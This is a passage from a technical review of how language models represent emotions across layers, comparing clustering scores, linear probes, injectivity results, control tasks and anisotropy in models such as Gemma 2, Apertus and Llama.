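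*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this. It covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell fitted a rotation and a single rescaling to map one model's emotion vectors onto another's, then checked whether an emotion left out of the fit landed nearest to its counterpart. When the two models' vectors came from stories on different topics, 87% to 92% of the emotions did. Comparing only the words in the two sets of stories, without any language model, correctly matched about 88%.

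### Does the meaning change in the last layers?

In the replication, an emotion's nearest neighbours at layer 31 of base Gemma 2 27B are typically still its nearest neighbours at layer 43. Hollowell therefore concludes that the late change concerns magnitude and output and is "not a semantic reorganization". He links the change to the length of the hidden states, which grows from an average of about 940 at layer 0 to 29,200 at layer 42, drops to 25,100 at layer 43, and reaches 42,900 at the last layer. The drop is the only large decrease in the network, and Hollowell attributes it to the model's final normalisation.

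The drop in length does not explain the new arrangement well, because shrinking all the vectors by the same factor leaves their cosine similarities unchanged. The final normalisation cannot have caused the drop, since it acts only after layer 45 and Hollowell read the hidden states before it. The drop must therefore come from what layer 43 adds to the residual stream. If each concept still has the same neighbours at layer 43, the drop has already happened without changing them.

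The neighbours do change after that. Suppose layers 41 to 43 share 9.55 neighbours with layer 31, like the band before them. For all five layers to average 8.47, the last two must then average

$$\frac{5 \times 8.47 - 3 \times 9.55}{2} \approx 6.85$$

which is about as low as in the first twelve layers. If some of the loss occurred earlier, the last two layers would have lost less. Still, the average suggests that about three of an emotion's ten neighbours are different there.

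This need not mean that the model groups emotions differently. Hollowell's fear family has 29 members, so "scared" could have three different neighbours and still be surrounded by words for fear. At layer 31, on average, 76% of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own family. Hollowell has released the vectors for every layer, so anyone could calculate this share for layer 45 using the same families. He is right that the meaning has not been reorganised if the share is still close to 76%, but a much lower share would mean that the late layers have mixed the families.

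The first component gives some reason to think that the change involves more than near-synonyms changing places. Its share of the variance rises to about 42% in the last layer, but it correlates less with valence in the last five layers than in the fourteen before them.

### Five models keep the map

This late change is unusual among the six models in the Hollowell study. For each model, Hollowell took seven layers from the middle to the last (layers 24 to 45 in the 27B models), correlated their tables of cosine similarities pair by pair, and averaged the results. The average correlation was between 0.992 and 0.993 for five of the models and 0.949 for base 27B, which rose to 0.994 without layer 45. The 0.949 matches base 27B's RSA for the last five layers only by coincidence.

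We can work out from these figures how different layer 45 is. Seven layers make 21 pairs, and six of them include layer 45. Those six correlations must average

$$\frac{21 \times 0.949 - 15 \times 0.994}{6} \approx 0.84$$

The map built from embeddings alone had an RSA of 0.882 with the map from layer 31, in the middle of the model. So the last layer of base 27B resembles the layer 31 map less than a map based only on word choice does. In the instruction-tuned 27B model, the same average is at least 0.97.

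Sampling variation in the stories can't explain a difference this large. When Hollowell resampled each emotion's stories at the analysis layer, 95% of pairs of resampled maps had a similarity of at least 0.9976. He also re-extracted base 27B's vectors twice, with different random seeds, and layer 45 diverged both times.

These results also count against the explanation based on vector length. The map changes fastest between layers 43 and 44, after the drop in length. Hollowell finds that vector length changes late in the 27B models generally, but the tuned model's map diverges much less. He now leaves the cause open. Preparation for the next token is not enough to explain the change either, because the other five models also predict the next token and their maps stay in place.

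Training may affect whether the arrangement survives. The two 27B models have the same architecture and differ only in instruction tuning. Their maps are nearly identical at layer 43, where one minus the correlation between them is 0.006, but this difference rises to 0.088 at layer 44 and 0.176 at layer 45. With only one such pair, we can't tell whether large base models generally behave this way. Hollowell suggests repeating the study in another model family.

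### When the vectors point to their own words

In the same six models, a map can be in place long before its vectors are readable as words. Sofroniew and colleagues had multiplied Claude's emotion vectors by its unembedding matrix to see which tokens each one promotes. For "guilty", the top five were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". Hollowell extended this to every layer. He took the 140 emotions whose word is a single token and ranked each word among Gemma's 256,000 tokens, after applying the final normalisation as in the logit lens.

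In the base 27B model, the median rank is about 127,700 at layer 0, which is no better than chance. It is about 25,500 at layer 21 and falls to 6,300 at layer 23, around where the map settles. The median first drops below 1,000 at layer 29 and below 100 at layer 34, so a stricter threshold places the transition later. In the 2B and 9B models, the median is between 3,700 and 5,100 at layer 0.

At the last layer, the median rank in all six models is between 13 and 25 for negative emotions and between 18 and 42 for positive ones. This includes Base 27B, whose arrangement of emotions has changed by then, so its last-layer vectors still distinguish the emotions well enough to point to their names.

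Hollowell acknowledges that the method can exaggerate directions unrelated to emotion. The final normalisation multiplies some dimensions by up to about 82, and it is designed for complete hidden states, whereas an emotion vector is a difference between two averages. Poor ranks in early layers may mean only that the readout doesn't suit the vectors there. Valence is already visible in the embeddings of both 27B models, even though the emotion words are still unreadable there.

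### Opposite valence curves in Gemma 4 and Apertus

Other models show very different valence curves. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) and the open model Apertus-8B (32 layers). They had each model write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then ran both models on both sets. The table gives the highest correlations of the first component with valence and of the second with arousal.

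| Model | Author of the stories | Best valence correlation | Best arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.17 (layer 18) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 (layer 13 or 16; the paper gives both) | 0.21 (layer 40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.41 (layer 31) |

In Apertus, the valence correlation is near zero through the first half of the network, exceeds 0.60 at layer 21 and stays high. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks before the middle. When measured on stories written by Apertus, it then falls to nearly zero by layer 18 and recovers only to about 0.2 in the last layers. Judging by this curve alone, Gemma-4-E4B would seem to discard valence halfway through.

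However, the overall arrangement of emotion concepts hardly changes at that point. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared layers using CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, which was at least 0.73 between any two layers of Gemma-4-E4B and changed smoothly. They conclude that the model preserves valence information even when the first component no longer tracks it.

A small change in the map can produce such a collapse. Suppose the emotions vary along a valence direction with variance 11 and along an unrelated direction with variance 10, so the first principal component is valence. If the next layer changes the variances to 10 and 11, the first component becomes the unrelated direction, and its correlation with valence falls from 1 to 0. Yet no distance between two emotions changes by more than 5%.

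A high CKA score does not prove that valence is still represented, because CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance and can stay high when a direction with less variance disappears. A better test would be to predict valence ratings from several components at each layer and check the predictions on emotions left out of the fit.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the direction most closely related to valence changes across layers. In Apertus, on its own stories, the cosine similarity between these directions never exceeded 0.49 in magnitude. Some of this may be noise because there were so few stories. If texts vary equally in both studies, an average over nine stories has a standard error more than eleven times that of an average over 1,200. But RSA and CKA would not detect a real rotation, so a valence direction found at one layer may not work at another even if the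 arrangement of concepts is stable.

### What averaging and cleaning hide

The arrangement of emotion concepts can stay stable even if individual texts overlap considerably. In the replication, Hollowell measured how strongly each emotion's stories activate its vector at layer 31, compared with ordinary documents. The median difference across emotions was 2.08 standard deviations of the ordinary text, and the smallest was 1.01. If both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, the best threshold would sort about 85% of texts correctly for the median emotion and 69% for the weakest. Stories about fear are probably harder to distinguish from stories about sadness than from ordinary documents.

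The cleaning step can hide a decline that a silhouette score would show. In the earlier example, four messages sit at (0, 0), (0, 4), (2, 0) and (2, 4), where the first coordinate varies with emotion and the second with subject. Their silhouette for emotion is -0.19. If neutral texts vary mostly by subject, cleaning removes the second coordinate and leaves the messages at 0, 0, 2 and 2, with a perfect silhouette of 1. A later layer could stretch the subject direction much further without changing the cleaned map.

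In base Gemma 2 27B, cleaning removes 18% of the variance among the emotion vectors. The directions it removes were chosen to account for half of the variance among the neutral dialogues, so cleaning probably affects distances between individual texts more than distances between emotion vectors.

Cleaning can also change what the first component represents. In the embeddings of the base 2B model, Hollowell found that the component's correlation with valence was 0.03 before cleaning and 0.49 after. He computes the directions to remove separately for each layer, so the cleaning itself could cause part of a change across layers. Since he has released both raw and cleaned vectors, researchers could check whether each model's raw map is as stable in the last layers as the cleaned one.

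## Does weaker clustering mean that information has been lost?

Weaker clustering does not show that a model has lost information. In exact arithmetic, different texts almost certainly produce different hidden states in every layer after layer 0, so the information that distinguishes a frightened message from a sad one is still there in principle. A silhouette score doesn't measure whether a simple classifier can find that information or whether the model uses it.

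### Three meanings of "lost"

If the silhouette score for fear falls over the last layers, a researcher might conclude that these layers lose information about fear. Strictly, that loss would mean that frightened and sad messages have identical hidden states, so no method could tell them apart.

Weaker clustering could also mean that the hidden states still differ, but a simple classifier such as a linear probe can no longer separate them. Suppose a layer places two frightened messages at (-1, 1) and (1, 1) and a sad one at (0, 0). A horizontal line at 0.5 separates the emotions. If the next layer sets the second coordinate to zero, the three points stay distinct, but the sad message now lies between the frightened ones. No straight line can separate it from both, so a linear probe classifies at most two of the three correctly. No information has been lost, because the second coordinate was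 the square of the first, and a nonlinear probe can recover it by squaring the first.

Finally, the emotion could be easy to read but have no effect on what the model writes. Iyer and colleagues stress that neither clusters nor probes show that a model uses a distinction when it generates text. Testing this requires intervening in the model, as Tak and colleagues did with activation patching. Even if the last layers erased the information about fear at one token, the rest of the reply could still depend on it, because attention at later tokens draws on that token's vectors from earlier layers.

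### Why one token's vector can gain information

Information theory sets a limit on what a series of processing steps can do. If $Y$ depends on $X$, and a system computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the quantity behind AMI. This is the data-processing inequality. No step can add information about $X$ that the previous step had already discarded.

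Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the inequality to image classifiers. Each layer works only from the output of earlier ones, so information about what a picture shows can't increase with depth. But when they trained linear probes at 17 points in ResNet-50, the error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output, rising only once, by one point. They explain this by distinguishing the amount of information from its usefulness for computation. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

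In a language model, the inequality applies to the hidden states at all positions together. It doesn't apply to one position on its own, because attention brings in information from elsewhere. For position $i$, layer $l$ computes

$$h_i^{(l)} = F_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

so $h_i^{(l)}$ can contain more about the text than $h_i^{(l-1)}$ did. This is why Zhang and Zhong's last-token probes could start at chance and then improve. The inequality does imply that the last token's vector in the final layer can't contain more about the emotion than all the hidden states of any earlier layer combined.

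### The proof that different prompts stay distinct

The inequality allows information to shrink from layer to layer, but a theorem suggests that it normally doesn't. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a decoder-only transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different hidden states at their last tokens.

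For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $r(s; \theta)$ be the final hidden state at the last token when the model has parameters $\theta$. The proof studies the squared distance between the two states as a function of the parameters:

$$f(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

If every component of the network is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, then so is $f$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different representations. If the prompts end in different tokens, the embeddings alone can separate them. If they end in the same token, one attention head can copy an earlier token that differs into the last position.

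Training starts from random parameters, which have zero probability of falling in a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient-descent step can stretch or bend the space of parameters but can't squeeze a region that has volume into one that has none. So training doesn't move the model into the exceptional set either. Because the number of prompts up to a given length is finite, the result holds for all of them at once.

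The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, a finite context length, random initial parameters from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also covers training on small batches. However, developers usually train large language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to most models in this field. One can also build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

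Nikolaou and colleagues prove the result for the last token's vector in the final layer. Because the model computes that vector from the hidden states of any earlier layer, the full set of hidden states at each layer must also identify the prompt. The proof should also work for the last token alone in an intermediate layer, since a transformer cut off after layer 10, for example, is itself a transformer. It fails at layer 0, where all prompts ending in the same token can share a vector. The hidden state of an earlier token identifies only the text up to that token. The theorem doesn't cover averages over tokens, which Choi and Weber used for their probes.

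In exact arithmetic, the last token's representation probably identifies the whole text from the first layer through the last. The strict amount of information about emotion would then be the same at layer 1 as at layer 30, so it can't explain the rise in probe accuracy over those layers or any late fall.

### Tests for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for prompts that share a hidden state. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all roughly 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none in any model or layer they tested. The table shows the smallest distance between any two states.

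| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 1.274 for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but both values are far above the threshold. The distances grow with depth, but this doesn't show that deeper layers separate texts better, because hidden states can become much longer with depth, as they do in Gemma 2 27B. Longer vectors are further apart even if the angles between them stay the same.

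A random sample could miss the prompts most likely to collide, so Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They again found no collisions among the resulting pairs, about 343 billion in Gemma3-1B. No search can cover all prompts, and the test is easy to pass because two hidden states a thousandth of a unit apart count as distinct even if no practical classifier could use the difference.

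### Finite precision

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the guarantee for exact arithmetic can fail. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits. Some prompts of that length must therefore share a last-token state, and Llama-3.1-8B accepts much longer ones. But a GoEmotions comment has at most 30 tokens, or about 510 bits, so the vector has ample room for it.

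Rounding could erase differences even between short texts. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart. If later layers raise one entry of the residual stream to 1,000, a difference of 1 from an early layer can disappear from that entry. Two texts end up with identical representations only if this happens in every entry where they differ.

The collision tests suggest that this is rare. When Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models with 4 or 8 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest distances grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. This is only an indirect test, since rounding the weights changes the model slightly but doesn't round its hidden states. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested the hidden states directly and found no exact collisions between last-token states at any layer of the LLaMA-3 and Qwen models,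 even after rounding activations to 8 bits.

### Distinct hidden states can still be hard to read

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states at one layer. It recovers the tokens from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on the tokens recovered so far plus a candidate for the next one, and keeps the candidate whose hidden state matches. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, this takes at most $T \times V$ trials. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

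SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position, which makes the task much easier because the algorithm has to recover only one new token from each vector. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last token's hidden state to future work.

Failure to recover a text doesn't mean that the information is missing. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2's last layer, again with all positions. The search reconstructed 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidate tokens. The hidden states were equally informative in both cases, so the gain came from the better search.

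Reading a whole text from one vector is far harder. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct web texts from the last token's vector in the last layer. For BERT and for small Llama and Qwen models, the decoders recovered 35% to 40% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5% to 6% in 512-token texts. In a separate experiment with 512-token texts, a decoder recovered 4.7% of the tokens from an untrained transformer and 5.0% from one trained to predict the next token. Networks that Badger trained to reproduce their input recovered over 95% of the tokens in 256-token texts, so a single vector can hold much more readable information than it does after next-token training.

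Badger distinguishes between a model that gives every text in a collection a different vector, which he considers almost guaranteed, and a model that someone can invert with a feasible amount of computing. The same distinction applies to studies of emotion, although they need to recover far less than the full text. The injectivity theorem rules out one explanation for weaker clusters, that the model gives different texts the same vector. It does not show that any layer represents emotion well, because it also covers randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing.

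### Readable emotions without clear clusters

The seven-model GoEmotions study shows that clustering and readability can differ widely within a single layer. Iyer and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters on 36,308 comments. When they ran k-means with 28 groups on each layer, the best AMI with the 28 labels was between 0.171 and 0.213. Agreement rose with size among the Llama models, but it fell from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and was nearly the same in the two Qwen models.

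The two groups with the highest silhouette score divide the comments roughly by valence. They matched the positive and negative labels 78% to 84% of the time, counting both classes equally. Neutral and ambiguous comments didn't follow the split as closely. Three to six groups were enough to reach 95% of the best agreement with the seven emotion families, and two to four were enough for the four sentiment classes.

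These broad groups had internal structure. With 28 groups, two comments with the same label had a probability of 0.140 to 0.176 of being in the same group. The probability was 0.050 to 0.060 for different labels from the same family and about 0.03 for labels from different families. Fear and nervousness was one of the three most frequently mixed pairs in every model. In the final layer, comments with labels from the same family were still more likely to share a group than comments with labels from different families.

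Iyer and colleagues then trained linear probes on 70% of the comments and tested them on 15%. Macro F1 was 0.360 to 0.404 for the 28 emotions, 0.514 to 0.556 for the seven families, and 0.623 to 0.654 for the four sentiment classes. The scores for the 28 emotions are far above the 0.02 that a probe would get by always predicting neutral, so the trained probes could distinguish much finer categories than the best two-way split shows.

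These values are imprecise, because grief counts as much as any other label but has only about six test comments. The probes also don't show whether fear and nervousness remain separable, since one probe covered all 28 labels at once.

The probes also did better than the models' own answers, which had a macro F1 between 0.055 and 0.289 when Iyer and colleagues gave the models the list of labels. But the probes were trained on about 25,000 comments that showed how the raters used each label, and the models were not given this information. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the models fail to use what they encode.

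Iyer and colleagues report each model's probe results at only one layer, the one where the clusters matched the 28 labels best. These results show that a probe can recover the labels where clusters are weak, but not whether it can do so equally well in later layers, after the clusters weaken further. Running the same probe on every layer would answer this, and the hidden states needed for it already exist.

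The agreement with labels also depends strongly on method, as checks on Llama-3.2-1B show:

| Input and readout | Best AMI with 28 labels |
|---|---|
| comment alone | 0.106 |
| prompt asking for the emotion, final position | 0.171 |
| the same, with all 28 labels listed | 0.135 |
| prompt asking for the emotion, average over the comment | 0.045 |
| prompt asking for the emotion, average over the whole prompt | 0.042 |

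Switching from the final position to an average reduces the agreement by about three quarters, far more than the difference between any two models. Iyer and colleagues ran this comparison only on their smallest model, so the effect may differ in the others.

The choice of algorithm may also matter. The family pattern was stable across k-means settings, but less so with agglomerative clustering, which starts with every comment in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Depending on the model, labels from the same family were grouped together more often than labels from different families in 35% to 93% of the agglomerative settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 10% to 80%. This check also used cosine distance and at most 100 comments per label, so we can't tell which change weakened the pattern.

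Iyer and colleagues describe their overall result as "overcompression" relative to the human labels. They suggest that the models may represent fine distinctions only weakly, or may arrange them along gradients and hierarchies that k-means can't capture. The probe results partly support the second explanation. An AMI of 0.2 therefore means that the comments don't form 28 separate clusters, but it doesn't mean that four fifths of the emotional information is missing.

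### The same gap in image networks

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, compared clustering and linear probes across the layers of an image network. They trained a ResNet-50 on the labels of 13 broad categories, each made up of four unrelated kinds of object, but gave it no labels for the kinds. At each layer, they checked whether clustering the images within a category recovered the four kinds, and whether a linear probe could identify them. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. Agreement between clusters and kinds also tended to rise, but it fluctuated, even between neighbouring layers.

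Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, found a larger gap between probe accuracy and clustering in ResNet152, an image classifier. The study used 90,000 pictures from 300 classes and density-peak clustering. Probe accuracy rose almost linearly through the network, while the ARI between clusters and classes stayed near zero until the last few layers and then climbed to about 0.6. The classes gradually became more separable, but a researcher looking only at clusters would think that the network recognised the objects suddenly.

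A result from VGG19, another image network, most closely resembles the late decline in language models. Two large clusters, one mostly of animals and one mostly of objects, matched those categories fairly well. After a pooling step, which shrinks the image representation by keeping only the largest values, the ARI dropped because the algorithm merged the two clusters into one. Doimo found that pooling had moved the clusters closer together without mixing their members.

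These findings show that cluster agreement can stay flat or fall while the classes remain separable, but not that this happens to emotions in language models. A language model's last layers, unlike an image classifier's, aren't trained to output the categories that the researchers measured.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

High accuracy on new texts shows that a probe can read a label from the hidden states, but the model may not have fully worked out the label, because the probe may have computed part of it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the input. The injectivity theorem suggests that the hidden states of most language models do preserve it.

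Their solution is a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
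|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising random ones. This matters for Zhang and Zhong's study because its two-layer probes are more flexible than linear ones.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Emotion accuracy drops by only about one to three points in late layers, and this might be because probes can exploit particular words less easily there. Researchers could test this by assigning a random emotion to each topic, or to each text's last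 word, and measuring how accurately probes predict these random labels at every layer.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to hidden states taken from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a given state will succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, so they detected more than position. Their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

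Control tasks can also mislead, because high control accuracy can come from words that are easy to read from the hidden states as well as from an overly powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags and therefore seemed unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states contain no information about the control task. A random tag still depends on the word, and hidden states encode which word they came from.

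A useful way to express all this is to measure information relative to a set of allowed readers, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information about a label $y$ in a hidden state $h$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that these readers can achieve without access to $h$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$ is the lowest they can achieve with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, usable information can rise with depth, because a layer can do computations that a linear classifier can't. It can also fall when a layer undoes such computations, as with the three messages at the start of this section.

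A trained probe can underestimate the usable information in a layer. Researchers should retune the penalty, add training data and try a more flexible probe before attributing low accuracy to the layer.

### What each combination of results implies

Each row of the table describes a change from one layer to a later one, for the same texts and readout position. "Silhouette" means the silhouette score for the human labels.

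| Result | What it implies | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette falls, linear probe stays accurate | The labels are as readable as before, and the distances now reflect other differences more | Which directions grew or shrank |
| Silhouette and linear probe fall, flexible probe stays accurate | The information is present but no longer linearly readable | Whether the flexible probe also does well on a control task |
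| Silhouette and all probes fall | The labels are harder to read at this position, though not necessarily gone | Penalty, amount of training data, other token positions |
| Silhouette is steady, linear probe falls | Average distances hide a loss near the boundaries, or the probe suits the later layer less well | Errors by class, and a new penalty for each layer |
| Silhouette is steady, AMI or ARI with discovered clusters falls | The algorithm has merged classes or split the texts by something else | Whether the new clusters mix classes or combine whole ones |
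| Real and control accuracy fall by the same amount | The later layer may simply make memorising harder | Selectivity at every layer |
| Silhouette for single texts falls, emotion vectors keep their neighbours | Texts overlap more, but the relations between the averages survive, as they largely do in Gemma 2 | A probe on single texts |
| Linear probe stays accurate, changing the direction it reads has no effect on the output | The label is readable, but the model doesn't use that direction for this output | Interventions at earlier layers and other tokens |

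## What changes the geometry of the last layers?

Clusters can weaken near the output because later layers make texts differ in ways unrelated to the label. At least four things could add these differences: hidden-state vectors that grow longer, a few dimensions that dominate the rest, the normalisation after the last layer, and the shift towards predicting the next token. Researchers have observed each in at least one model but have rarely checked whether it causes the weakening.

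### One unrelated direction is enough

Suppose frightened and sad messages differ along one axis. The frightened messages average +1 and the sad ones -1, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can replace the plain average distances in the silhouette formula with root-mean-square distances. (Plain averages give somewhat different numbers here but the same pattern.) If $\Delta$ is the distance between the two group means and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation within each group along axis $j$, then

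$$d_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{2\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad d_{\text{between}} = \sqrt{\Delta^2 + 2\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad s \approx 1 - \frac{d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

On this one axis, the silhouette is about 0.67, and a threshold at zero misclassifies about 2% of the messages. A later layer then adds a second axis unrelated to emotion, such as how likely a comma is to come next, along which both groups have a standard deviation of 3. The silhouette falls to about 0.09, but the same threshold on the first axis still misclassifies the same 2% of messages.

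| Layout | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion axis alone | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0.67 |
| With the unrelated axis | 4.30 | 4.74 | 0.09 |
| The same, whitened | 1.55 | 2.37 | 0.35 |

Whitening, in the last row, centres the data and rescales it so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. If $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix over all texts, a common version is

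$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

In the example, the variance over all messages is 1.25 on the emotion axis (0.25 within the groups and 1 between them) and 9 on the unrelated axis. Whitening divides the emotion axis by 1.12 and the unrelated axis by 3, so the unrelated axis loses most of its weight.

This works well only because the example has so few axes. Suppose we add 98 more, all unrelated to emotion and each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Before whitening, they barely affect the silhouette, which is still 0.09. But whitening gives each of them as much variance as the emotion axis, and the silhouette drops to 0.008. A low score after whitening can therefore mean that whitening has amplified thousands of small, irrelevant directions.

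### When all hidden states point the same way

Hidden states often point in similar directions, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. This property, called anisotropy, does not necessarily prevent clustering.

If we give every message in the two-axis example a third coordinate of 100, the average cosine similarity between messages rises to about 0.999. The Euclidean silhouette stays the same, as with any shared offset, but cosine distances become tiny. For an offset of length $M$ at right angles to the other axes and much longer than the differences between texts, the cosine distance between messages $x$ and $y$ is approximately

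$$1 - \cos(x, y) \approx \frac{\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{2M^2}$$

The average cosine distance is about 0.0009 within groups and 0.0011 between them. The factor $2M^2$ appears in both averages and cancels in the silhouette score, which is about 0.18. Cosine distance here behaves like squared distance, so the score is higher than the 0.09 that unsquared distance would give. Doubling the offset divides every cosine distance by four and leaves the score at about 0.18.

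There are two exceptions. If the offset lies along the emotion axis itself, frightened and sad messages at 101 and 99 on that axis point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero. Rounding can also make the score unusable. In bfloat16, numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so both average similarities in the example would round to exactly 1.

A large shared offset therefore does little to lower the silhouette. Anisotropy lowers it mainly when the texts also vary a lot in directions unrelated to the label, or when a few such directions dominate.

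### How anisotropic are real models?

The most extreme values come from old models. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) wanted to correct a test that uses cosine similarity to measure social bias in word vectors. They ran each model on Wikipedia text, took 2,000 vectors from its last layer, and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs. They also measured how well the cosine similarity of two words matched human ratings of their relatedness in the WordSim-353 benchmark.

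| Model, from 2018 or 2019 | Average cosine similarity | After whitening | Match with human ratings | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.560 | 0.658 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.446 | 0.559 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.263 | 0.620 |

If the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine similarity is roughly the share of their squared length that comes from the shared offset. In GPT-2, the differences between texts would then make up about 0.3% of the squared length.

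Whitening removes the offset and also shrinks dominant directions. Ono and colleagues didn't test the two steps separately, so we can't tell which one produced GPT-2's large gain. On a sentence similarity benchmark, whitening lowered BERT's match with human ratings from 0.633 to 0.578, and two models trained specifically to compare sentences also did slightly worse. The study did not test clustering or any layer before the last.

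Anisotropy doesn't always increase towards the output. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) found that average cosine similarity fell from 0.73 at layer 8 to 0.61 at the output in multilingual BERT, but rose from 0.92 to 0.99 in XLM-R, a 12-layer relative of RoBERTa. They used translated sentences for layer 8 and Wikipedia for the output, so part of each difference may come from the texts.

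The cause of anisotropy is still disputed. One explanation is that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction and the other vectors follow. But Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found strong anisotropy in models that read single characters or bytes, and in transformers for speech and images, so rare tokens can't fully explain it. They also fed random token vectors with a shared offset into an untrained BERT layer. The outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs, whatever the size of the offset. Larger offsets made attention focus more sharply on particular tokens, and they suggest that training may favour anisotropy for this reason. Under either explanation, anisotropy can arise for reasons unrelated to how a model represents particular concepts or emotions.

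### Longer vectors, dominant dimensions and the final normalisation

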